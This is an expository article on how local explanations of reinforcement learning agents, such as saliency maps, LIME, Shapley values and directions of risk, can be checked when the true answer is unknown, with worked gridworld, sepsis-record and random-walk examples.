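# Checking local explanations of reinforcement learning agents when the true answer is unknown

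## What does a local explanation of a reinforcement learning agent claim?

Explainable reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to explain the behaviour of agents trained by trial and error. An agent is a system that acts, such as software that plays a video game, steers a car or recommends the next step in a patient's treatment. A local explanation gives a reason for what the agent did in one situation, or names a change to that situation that would have altered the action or the danger. A global explanation describes the agent's behaviour overall, for example by replacing a neural network with a decision tree that acts in much the same way. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreed way of classifying them.

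Many local methods are post hoc, meaning that researchers train the agent first and look for explanations afterwards. These methods often treat the agent as a black box, so researchers can only feed it inputs and record its outputs. Different kinds of explanation claim quite different things, so the evidence that could show one to be wrong depends on what it claims.

### Agents, returns and risk

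The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a numerical reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A state usually consists of features, such as a car's speed or a patient's blood pressure. The agent's policy, $\pi$, gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

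*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a world small enough to solve by hand. The world is a two-by-two grid with the coordinates $x$ (west to east) and $y$ (south to north) as features, and the goal lies beyond the northern edge. Every move gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal gives $+10$. The best policy is to go north from every square.

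The return is the sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t+k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the small grid $\gamma$ is 1. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on. Under the always-north policy a southern square has value 8 (two moves at a cost of 1 each, then the 10) and a northern square has value 9. In the south-western square the action value of north is also 8, while that of east is 7, because the detour costs one more move.

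Risk has the same shape, with failure in place of reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines the risk of a state under a policy as the probability that the run starting there ends in an error state:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = P(s_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \mid s_0 = s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of error states and $s_i$ the state after $i$ steps. Suppose that the western column of the grid is icy, and that every move north from a western square has a 10% chance of sending the agent into a pit. The always-north policy then has a risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ from the south-western square, 0.10 from the north-western one and zero from the eastern squares. Count only the next move, and the risk in the south-west drops to 0.10. Let the agent step east first, and it drops to zero. A figure for risk means nothing until someone states the policy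 and the time horizon.

This agent's policy is one word long, so nobody needs a method to explain it. People want explanations for more complex agents, like those that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained on old video games in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The network takes each frame as an 80-by-80 grid of brightness values, passes it through four layers of filters and a memory of 256 units, and then outputs a choice of action. Anyone with access to the network can inspect every weight, but reading the weights doesn't explain the agent's choices.

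### The kinds of local explanation

A saliency map colours the parts of an image by how much they affected the agent's output. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. For the policy, the score at pixel $(i,j)$ is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$, where $I$ is the original sequence of frames, $I'$ is the same sequence with its latest frame blurred around $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of raw action scores that the network turns into probabilities. The claim is that these pixels mattered to the choice. It includes no reason, and no direction either, because squaring removes the sign. When the maps for a strong Pong agent highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly the ball, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable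 opponent. They may be right, but that is a further claim about strategy, which a map of sensitive pixels cannot establish alone. Other saliency methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. A gradient has a sign, but changing the pixels in the direction it gives tends to produce images unlike any the game could show.

An attribution gives each feature a number. One widely used method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered copies of the situation, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most:

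$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{(z,z') \in \mathcal{Z}} k_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the situation and $f$ is the output being explained, say the probability that the agent brakes. $\mathcal{Z}$ is the collection of altered copies of $x$. For each copy, $z$ is the version the model receives, and $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which human-readable parts of $x$ are still present. The candidate explanation $g$ comes from a family $G$ of simple models, normally weighted sums $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ with one weight in $w$ per part. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ grows with the complexity of $g$; Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite when more than $K$ weights are nonzero. Nearness is $k_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how far "near" extends. $\xi(x)$ is the simple model that fits best.

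A LIME weight is therefore a claim that, close to this situation, the presence of this part raises or lowers the output by about that amount. In the opening example of Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and a headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. They concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the situation, there may be no weighted sum that is faithful to it. A poor fit on the altered copies gives some warning of this. A good fit offers little reassurance, though, if the copies are situations that the agent could never meet.

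Shapley values take a different route to the same kind of answer. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on them. The share of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr).$$

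$F$ is the set of all players, and $C$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. Vertical bars give the number of members in a group, and $v(C)$ is what the group achieves without the others. The bracket at the end is the gain when $i$ joins $C$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ join before $i$, so the formula gives the average gain from $i$ joining, taken over all orders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties form a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets one third.

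For an agent, the players are features and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. One example is the action value of north in the south-western square of the original grid, without ice. When neither coordinate is known, the output is the average over the four squares, 8.5. Learning $y$ lowers it to 8 and learning $x$ changes nothing, whichever comes first. So $y$ receives −0.5 and $x$ receives 0, which add up to the change from 8.5 to 8. The −0.5 describes a prediction of the return, not the agent's behaviour, because the agent goes north whatever $y$ is. The 2025 paper therefore treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as three separate things to explain, with separate Shapley values for the agent's performance.

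A trained policy also doesn't define what it would do with a feature missing. One approach fills the gap with values drawn without regard to the known features, which can produce combinations that never occur. Another draws only values that occur with the known ones, which can give credit to a feature the model ignores. If the output is $X_1$, and $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$, then $X_2$ gets no credit under the first approach and some under the second. Both answers are correct, but the first describes what the function uses and the second describes what information the feature carries. "This feature mattered" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies what the feature's absence means. Beechey and colleagues give the example of two vehicles that turn right at the same road sign, which shows a direction and a distance. Without the direction, one vehicle would choose at random, while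 the other would still turn right based on the distance alone. The attribution for the first vehicle is 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, and for the second it is 0.25 for each, although both vehicles did the same thing.

A counterfactual explanation takes the form "had this been different, the agent would have acted differently". *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) traces the usual method to supervised learning. The method searches for an altered input $x'$ that minimises $\lambda(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$. The first term is small when the output is close to the desired $y'$, the second is small when $x'$ is close to the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Anyone with access to the policy can easily check part of the claim by feeding it $x'$ and seeing what it does. It is much harder to show that the change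 is possible or that it identifies what the decision depended on, and many different counterfactuals usually fit one decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws on a version that keeps the starting state but changes the actions, claiming that a different sequence of actions would have led to a better outcome. Running the policy cannot confirm this, because the claim is also about how the environment would have responded.

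A direction of risk makes a larger claim about the environment. *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021) defines it as a vector over the state features such that moving the state along it raises risk, and estimates it with a linear model fitted to nearby reachable states. In the paper's example, a simulated two-legged robot, the vector means that raising the angle and speed of the front leg from its current position leads towards a fall. On the icy grid, fitting a plane to the four risks, weighted equally, gives slopes of −0.145 for $x$ and −0.045 for $y$, so the fitted risk rises to the west and the south. The claim about $y$ is true in the south-western square, where a step up in $y$ lowers the risk from 0.19 to 0.10, but false in the south-eastern square, where the risk is zero and the same step leaves it at zero.

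### What sequential decisions add

Unlike an image classifier, an agent affects its own later inputs through its actions. A change in one feature can therefore affect the outcome both directly, through the environment, and through everything the policy does differently afterwards. On the icy grid, moving the always-north agent one square east removes all its risk. If the policy instead steered the agent back west whenever it was in the south-eastern square, the same shift would leave the risk at 0.19.

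The cause of an action may also lie many steps earlier. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a grid in which the agent must fetch a key and open the lock of the same colour. In their example, the agent moves right because it picked up the blue key some time ago. An attribution over the features of the current state cannot include that cause unless the state records the key.

Some changes to an agent's features are impossible, and others take many moves. The coordinates of a goal may be among the features although nothing in the game can move the goal. Two squares on either side of a long wall have almost the same coordinates but may be dozens of moves apart, so *RACCER* (2023) rejects distance between features as a measure of how obtainable a counterfactual is. Davoodi and Komeili ask that an explanation use "actionable features", those for which a person can picture a sequence of actions that would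 change them. A method that ignores these limits queries the policy on out-of-distribution inputs, situations unlike any met in training, where its output may mean little. In supervised learning, a fixed data set shows what realistic inputs look like, but the states an agent encounters depend on its policy.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. The paper is about language models, but its terms are now used well beyond them. A text generator trained on explanations written by humans will almost automatically produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a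 model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it, and suggest that this may be the worst case of all. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

An explanation can also describe a model correctly and still seem absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, and the explanation for one message rested on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These are absurd reasons, but the explanation was probably right, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who judged explanations by whether they made sense would have rejected it. The walking robot's explanation does make sense,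 but that doesn't show it is correct. Davoodi and Komeili find their result promising because, intuitively, swinging the front leg that way would make the robot fall on its face. A method that only listed whatever tends to topple robots would pass the same test, even if the leg wasn't the danger in that particular state.

Explanations in ordinary language make the confusion even easier. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to put an agent's policy into words, and notes that people understand such text easily but that its correctness is hard to ensure. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, and their conclusions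 can vary with the task and the model.

Better judges would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For similar reasons, nobody can supply a list of correct explanations to grade a method against, except in cases like the small grid, where the list is not needed. All the weights of a large network are available, but people cannot read from them what they want to know, such as which feature the action depended on or which direction is dangerous. For a claim about risk, the environment's response may also be unknown. People ask for an explanation because they do not know the mechanism, so they have nothing to compare the explanation with.

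## How was one method for explaining risk tested?

Davoodi and Komeili faced this difficulty in every environment they tried. Their method, presented at an IEEE conference in 2021, estimates a direction of risk using only a log of past transitions. They tested it on two simulated machines, a small gridworld, and intensive-care patient records. Some of the tests give evidence on whether the method can tell dangerous states from safe ones. But a method could do that reliably and still estimate the direction incorrectly, so the direction has to be checked separately.

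### From a log to a direction

The method first turns the log into a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the log contains at least one transition from a state in the first to a state in the second. The method then marks a node as risky if it contains at least one fatal state, meaning a state in which a run ended in catastrophe, such as the robot falling over. It also marks a node as risky if every arrow out of it leads to a risky node, and it repeats this step until it finds no more risky nodes.

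The rule about arrows approximates an idea from research on safe exploration called the supercritical state. A state is supercritical if no policy can avoid reaching a fatal state from it. Nobody can try every policy, so Davoodi and Komeili require only that no *known* policy can avoid a fatal state.

To explain a state $s$, the method finds the nearest node and collects $S^*$, the set of nodes within $n$ arrows of it. It then represents each of these nodes by one state and fits a linear model to their risk labels. The model's weights form the vector $g$, the direction of risk. A positive weight on a feature means, roughly, that among the states the agent could soon reach, the risky ones tend to have higher values of that feature.

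These labels don't measure the risk of a given policy over a given time. On the icy grid, the always-north policy has a risk of 0.19 from the south-western square, but the method would still mark all four squares as safe because each has an exit that avoids the pit. It would also give a skilled agent and a clumsy one the same explanation in the same state, because the graph describes the environment. Davoodi and Komeili intended this, since they wanted a model they could build once and use for any agent, but it means $g$ describes where danger lies but not how likely a particular agent is to end up there.

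The marking rule can also overestimate what an agent can do, because it counts an arrow as an escape even if the transition happened only once, perhaps by luck. Loops cause a similar problem. If two doomed nodes have arrows to each other, neither is ever marked as risky, because each always has an arrow to an unmarked node.

### The node radius and the search depth

In a continuous environment, a new state joins an existing node if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$, the node radius, of that node's representative state. Otherwise it starts a new node. In Bipedal Walker, the simulated two-legged robot, each of the 24 features runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. A state can therefore join a node if it differs from the representative state by a fifth of the range in one feature, or by about 4% in all 24.

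If the radius is too small, hardly any states merge and each run becomes a separate path. Every state in a failed run, even the first, then counts as doomed because the graph contains no alternative path, while every state in a successful run counts as safe. The linear model has nothing to separate, since all the nodes within reach of any one state carry the same label. If the radius is too large, a single fatal state causes many safe states around it to count as doomed. The graph also gains paths that an agent may be unable to follow. For example, if one state in node A leads to node B, and a different state in B leads to node C, the graph contains a path from A to C that may not exist.

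Davoodi and Komeili found these trade-offs mostly gradual in continuous environments, though they publish no comparison of different radii. The amount of merging varied enormously among their own graphs:

| Environment | Logged states or transitions | Radius $\epsilon$ | Nodes | Log entries per node | Depth $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | 600,000 | 0.2 | 150,000 | 4 | 6 |
| Lunar Lander | 400,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 100 | 10 |
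| Walled gridworld | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 42 | 24,000 | 3 to 10 |
| Intensive-care records | 270,000 | 0.2 | 170,000 | 1.6 | not stated |

The depth $n$ matters at least as much. Suppose a spacecraft's only feature is its tilt, a whole number that each action raises or lowers by one. It crashes at +3 and at −6, and once it reaches −4 it can't recover and continues to −6. From a tilt of 0 with $n = 2$, it can't reach any risky state, so there is no direction to report. With $n = 3$, a straight line fitted to the labels (1 for risky, 0 for safe) rises towards +3. With $n = 4$ the line is flat, and with $n = 5$ it rises towards −5. The reported direction of risk has reversed, although the craft's starting tilt is the same. Davoodi and Komeili found their results relatively sensitive to $n$, but they add that the range of meaningful values was small and easy to explore. Without a known answer,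 though, they could only judge whether a value was meaningful by whether the output looked sensible.

### Evidence about the risk labels

For Bipedal Walker, about 900 of the 150,000 nodes (0.6%) were risky. This low share suggests that the radius was not far too small, because with a radius that small, every state in every fall during training would have counted as risky.

Davoodi and Komeili then compared three versions of the walking agent, with about 130,000, 320,000 and 700,000 epochs of training. At each step of a run, they counted the arrows between the agent's current node and the nearest risky one, stopping at six. They saw a noticeable difference between the agents. They did the same for Lunar Lander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft. Those agents had about 10,000, 23,000 and 350,000 epochs of training, and the count stopped at ten arrows. They found the distances informative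 even though an agent can fail this task without crashing, by landing in the wrong place.

This check is sensible, since labels that were pure noise should not separate good agents from bad ones, but it is easy to pass. A well-trained walker has a different gait from a beginner, so any number that tracked gait would also separate them. The plots showed only non-fatal runs, so the distances were never compared with an actual fall. A harder test would measure, over many runs, whether agents fall more often after a distance of one than after a distance of five.

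That test would be more precise if the forecast were a probability. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a model that learns, from an agent's past experience, the probability of entering an unsafe state in exactly $t$ steps. If such a model predicts 10% on many occasions, the agent should enter an unsafe state $t$ steps later on about a tenth of them. Even this test wouldn't check the direction, because a distance or a probability doesn't indicate which feature to change.

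### Evidence about the direction

Davoodi and Komeili checked the direction $g$ mainly by looking at it. Besides the single explanation about the robot's front leg, they plotted $g$ over a whole run of the least trained walker, with one column for each of 1,000 steps and one row for each of 24 features. The direction stayed much the same at most steps. From the weights on the hip joints, they concluded that the agent was liable to fall in one particular way throughout.

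Some of the largest weights, however, belonged to the robot's lidar, which measures the distance to the ground ahead. Davoodi and Komeili set these aside as unhelpful for showing why the agent fails. They wanted actionable features, meaning those that a person can picture how to change, and they regarded hull angle and vertical speed as hardly actionable either. Actionability is a good guide to which parts of an explanation to show people, but it is a poor test of whether the explanation is correct, because a reader can drop the weights that make no sense and then be impressed by those that remain.

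The discarded weights might have been a warning. A linear model can give a large weight to a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two features, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where the outcome depends only on $s$. The model recovers $s$ exactly as $x_1 - x_2$, so $x_2$ gets a weight of −1, as large as the weight on $x_1$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical case: when the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes, a model can diagnose better by subtracting the baseline for the patient's sex. Suppose that risk rises with $s$. Lowering $d$ lowers $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, which changes neither $s$ nor the risk, so it would be a mistake to read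 the −1 as meaning that lowering $x_2$ is dangerous.

The direction can also include symptoms of a fall. The walker's explanation included a drop in horizontal speed, which Davoodi and Komeili attributed to the robot slowing down as it falls. The linear fit depends only on which features accompany risk, so it cannot distinguish the causes of a fall from its effects.

Lunar Lander supplied better evidence. During part of a 192-step run, almost the entire direction of risk reversed. Davoodi and Komeili attribute this to the craft's tilt, because it was in danger of tipping too far to the left and then too far to the right. A method that always returned the same list of usual dangers could not have produced the reversal. Yet in the imaginary spacecraft above, the direction reversed with no change in tilt, only because more nodes came within reach. Davoodi and Komeili don't report how often the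 sign agreed with the tilt over the 192 steps, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. In their picture, a step with a barely detectable direction also looks as vivid as one with a strong direction, because each column is scaled to make its largest weight 1 or −1.

### The wall that LIME left out

In the gridworld, anyone could work out the right answer by looking at the map. Some tiles are passable, some are walls and some are lava, which is fatal. The agent sees a five-by-five patch of tiles and can step forward or turn. Nobody can act on an explanation like "more lava and less wall in this tile", so Davoodi and Komeili used the agent's $x$ and $y$ coordinates as actionable features instead. They built a graph of 42 nodes from a million transitions by a random agent. From the starting position, the method found no risky node at $n = 3$ or at any other depth they tried,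 up to 10, so it gave no direction.

Davoodi and Komeili then applied LIME to the same position. They shifted each coordinate at random by up to three tiles, dropped any position inside a wall, and labelled lava as 1 and everything else as 0. LIME gave the direction (53.74, 0), meaning that danger lay to the right, but walls made that move impossible. They concluded that LIME and similar methods do not suit reinforcement learning, where accurate explanations need information about transitions.

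The point about transitions is sound, but the comparison was unfair because Davoodi and Komeili's method used a million transitions and LIME used none. LIME was also applied to a different question, whether there was lava at nearby coordinates, and seems to have given the correct answer. Both methods fit a linear model to labelled states in the neighbourhood, so running LIME's fit on the states in $S^*$, with the same risk labels, would produce something very like Davoodi and Komeili's method. The experiment therefore compares two ways of choosing neighbours, and it gives a good reason to choose those the agent can reach. However, finding reachable states can require access to the agent's environment, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) points out for RACCER, which searches for counterfactuals among such states.

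The experiment also provides little evidence on whether the method's own directions are right, because the method produced none. If the agent had started a few tiles away, next to lava with no wall between them, the method would have produced a direction that anyone could check against the map.

### Intensive-care records

The last experiment used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and patients who met the criteria for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents here were the doctors. Davoodi and Komeili described each patient by 47 features at four-hour intervals. Some patients died after reaching a state that others survived, so they replaced the yes-or-no label with a number. Each node starts with

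$$R_0(s) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + \dfrac{s_{\text{fatal}}}{2\,s_{\text{total}}} & \text{if } s_{\text{fatal}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_{\text{total}}$ is the number of recorded states in the node and $s_{\text{fatal}}$ is the number of those in which a patient died. Risk then spreads backwards along the arrows:

$$R_{i+1}(s) = (1-l)\,R_i(s) + l\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k V(s,k)\,R_i(k)^2}{\sum_k V(s,k)}}.$$

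The sums run over the nodes $k$ that directly follow $s$, and $V(s,k)$ is the number of transitions from $s$ to $k$. The rate $l$ was 0.01, and the update ran 50 times.

The result is not a probability of death. A node in which one state out of 100 was fatal starts at 0.505, because Davoodi and Komeili wanted to keep the signal from fading as it spread. Squaring also gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If one of four equally common next nodes has a risk of 1 and the others have 0, the method gives 0.5, while a plain average would give 0.25.

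They plotted this number for two patients, one who died and one who recovered, and the risk was evident before the death. But they declined to claim success because "we have no robust way to prove the validity of it". They also used linear regression to fit directions of risk, but wrote that judging these would take real-world experiments, which health and ethical concerns may rule out. The records also reflect treatments that doctors chose according to how ill each patient was.

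Their caution was right, and the size of the graph is another reason for it. With 270,000 states in 170,000 nodes, at least 70,000 nodes must contain a single state. That is close to the situation Davoodi and Komeili warn about, in which each run becomes a separate thread. Suppose a patient died and shared no nodes with anyone else. If the final node keeps its starting value of 1, then after 50 updates the node four hours earlier has a risk of 0.39, and the two before that have risks of 0.09 and 0.01. A survivor on a separate thread has a risk of zero throughout. Because the patient's own death raises the earlier values, the plot would show risk climbing before death even if the 47 features were random numbers. A real test would need patients left out of the graph, and Davoodi and Komeili mention none.

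### Later work on the same problem

Saulières describes the method in a paragraph of his 2026 survey and reports no test of it. There seems to be no published replication or direct successor, but several groups have tested parts of the same idea more thoroughly.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used sepsis patients from the same database. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. They set a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, then estimate the action value of each treatment, assuming the best possible care afterwards. They prove that this value, with its sign reversed, is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve. At a true dead-end, the value is −1 for every treatment.

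Fatemi and colleagues first tried the method in a small gridworld with known dead-ends, where its values were correct in all but a few states. They then tested it on 2,942 patients held out of training. Up to 48 hours before the end of the record, it flagged 2.7% of those who died as being in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. This is far better evidence than a plot of two patients, but the numbers are small. If the percentages refer to the 282 test patients who died and the 2,660 who survived, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived. It also flags patients at an estimated value of −0.25, a long way from −1, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading the flag as a dead-end in the strict sense. The test can refute a claim that death was unavoidable, if the patient survives, but it can't confirm one, because another treatment might have saved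 a patient who died.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the expected outcome with the average over the worst outcomes. Their warnings came 10 hours earlier on average, and detection rose by 20%. Part of that lead is automatic, because the average of the worst outcomes can never be better than the overall average and so tends to cross the same threshold sooner. Neither study produces a direction over the patient's features.

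Researchers can test "no known escape" directly in a simulator. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran a robot-arm policy 500 times on household tasks, then returned the simulator to saved moments and let the policy continue. They define the point of no return as the earliest of these moments after which the estimated chance of recovery stays at or below 10%. Researchers could do the same for Bipedal Walker by restarting the robot from each of the 900 risky nodes under several policies. A single run that stayed upright would show that the label was wrong for that state, while repeated falls would support the label only for the policies tried.

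Individual contributions to a risk score are harder to test. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for robot policies that is a weighted sum of measurements of the network's internal activity, so it splits exactly into contributions. They gave these contributions names such as "gripper closing next" and kept a name only if it also fit episodes that weren't used to choose it. For names that describe a movement, they also held the internal feature at a high value while the robot ran. In one policy, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 movements. The experiment shows that these features affect how the robot moves, but not that raising one of them makes failure more likely, which is the kind of effect a direction of risk implies.

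## What would make a claim about risk true?

Before anyone can check a direction of risk, they have to decide which fact it should match. It could be a fact about the environment, such as whether a robot that leaned a little further forward would be more likely to fall. It could be a fact about the policy, such as which action it would choose in that position. Many trained agents also have a value function, which estimates the reward still to come, and a score may describe only that estimate. The relevant fact could also be how well the agent actually performs. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, but even an explanation of a single action can be about any of these facts. The correct direction can differ depending on which fact is chosen, and sometimes has the opposite sign.

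### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In Beechey and colleagues' two-by-two grid, where the best move is always north, a feature can have different scores for the predicted return and the agent's performance. In state 1, the south-western square, feature $y$ scored −0.5 for the predicted return. But an agent that couldn't observe $y$ would still go north and earn 8, so the correct score for $y$ is 0 for performance.

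Noughts and crosses gives the reverse case. An optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its predicted return is 0 from every position and every square scores 0 for the prediction. Beechey and colleagues look at a position where the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block the third square. Those two marks get the highest scores for performance, since an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to a value function to explain an agent, but this evidence suggests they explained only its predicted return.

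The framework is called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). In its 2025 version, Beechey and colleagues define three separate games, all with the features as players. When the target is behaviour, the payoff is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent knows only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

Here $s_C$ is the set of known values, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that it observes those values. When the target is a prediction, the estimated return of $s'$ replaces $\pi(s',a)$. When the target is an outcome, the payoff is the return the agent would actually receive if it acted on these averaged probabilities whenever it visited $s$ and followed its normal policy everywhere else.

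Their example is again the vehicle that reads a direction and a distance from road signs, now at two junctions in a row. Every move costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction the sign points right, but both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, for a return of 8. At the second the sign points left. A left turn returns 9, while a right turn takes the vehicle off the map and returns −1. The direction on the sign gets these scores:

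| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return earned) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction (estimated return) | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The distance gets the same scores, because on this route either feature is enough to identify the junction. At the second junction, a vehicle that knew neither feature would turn left half the time, for an average return of 4. Knowing the sign raises that to 9, and the two features share the gain of 5. At the first junction, knowing the sign doesn't raise the average return, although it determines which way the vehicle turns. It also lowers the forecast from an average of 8.5 to 8, because a vehicle at that junction has further to go. So the correct score for the same feature in the same state is 0.25, 0 or −0.25, depending on the question.

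A feature can even raise the outcome while lowering the prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent first guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess, so the clue gets a positive score for behaviour and for outcome. Its score for prediction is negative because learning that no letter was correct would have been better news, since only BB would have remained.

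Beechey and colleagues computed the Mastermind scores without sampling, but they warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms. They use the puzzle game Minesweeper to show how to follow up when the scores suggest one. Some unopened squares that hid mines had negative scores for outcome, and a natural reading was that seeing these squares made the agent more likely to open them. To check this hypothesis, they computed how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent would open it, and found that the contributions were positive. They also report a mistake in their own 2023 paper, where they had swapped the terms for two coordinates while interpreting the scores of a simulated taxi. Exact scores also require a lot of computation. According to *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), the number of terms in one explanation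 is the number of states times $2^n$ for $n$ features. For Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, that is more than 11 billion terms.

All of these scores compare knowing a feature with not knowing it. A claim about the direction of risk instead compares the feature's present value with a different value, so it needs its own definition of truth.

### Risk on a line

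Suppose a walker stands on a line of positions numbered 0 to 10. Position 0 is a fall, position 10 is the exit, and the run ends at either. From every other position, the walker steps left or right with equal probability. *Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) studies the same walk on a stretch of Madison Avenue, with a bar at one end and the walker's home at the other.

The risk of any state is the average risk of the states that may come next, weighted by their probabilities:

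$$\rho^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho^\pi(s').$$

$P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The equation holds wherever the run continues. Failure states have risk 1 and safe endings have risk 0. Writing $r(x)$ for the walker's risk at position $x$, this gives $r(0) = 1$, $r(10) = 0$ and, in between,

$$r(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r(x+1).$$

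Rearranging gives $r(x+1) - r(x) = r(x) - r(x-1)$, so every step to the right changes the risk by the same amount. Ten equal changes take it from 1 to 0, so each one must be −0.1, and

$$r(x) = 1 - \frac{x}{10}.$$

Moving one step to the right from position 3 provably lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.6.

Doyle and Snell prove that there is only one solution, using an argument that also works on two-dimensional grids. If there were two solutions, their difference would be 0 at both ends, and each value in between would be the average of its neighbours. The difference would then take its largest and smallest values at the ends, so it must be 0 everywhere. The same argument shows that the walker can't wander for ever, so the chances of falling and of reaching the exit add up to 1.

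Once the risks are known, the claim that raising feature $i$ by $\delta$ lowers the risk comes down to the sign of

$$\Delta_i(s) = \rho_H^\pi(s + \delta e_i) - \rho_H^\pi(s),$$

where $H$ is the time horizon and $e_i$ stands for a change in feature $i$ alone. The claim is true if this difference is negative. Changing the policy or the horizon changes the answer, as the move from position 3 to position 4 shows:

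| Walker | Horizon | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right with equal chance | None | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Left or right with equal chance | 10 steps | 0.344 | 0.227 | −0.117 |
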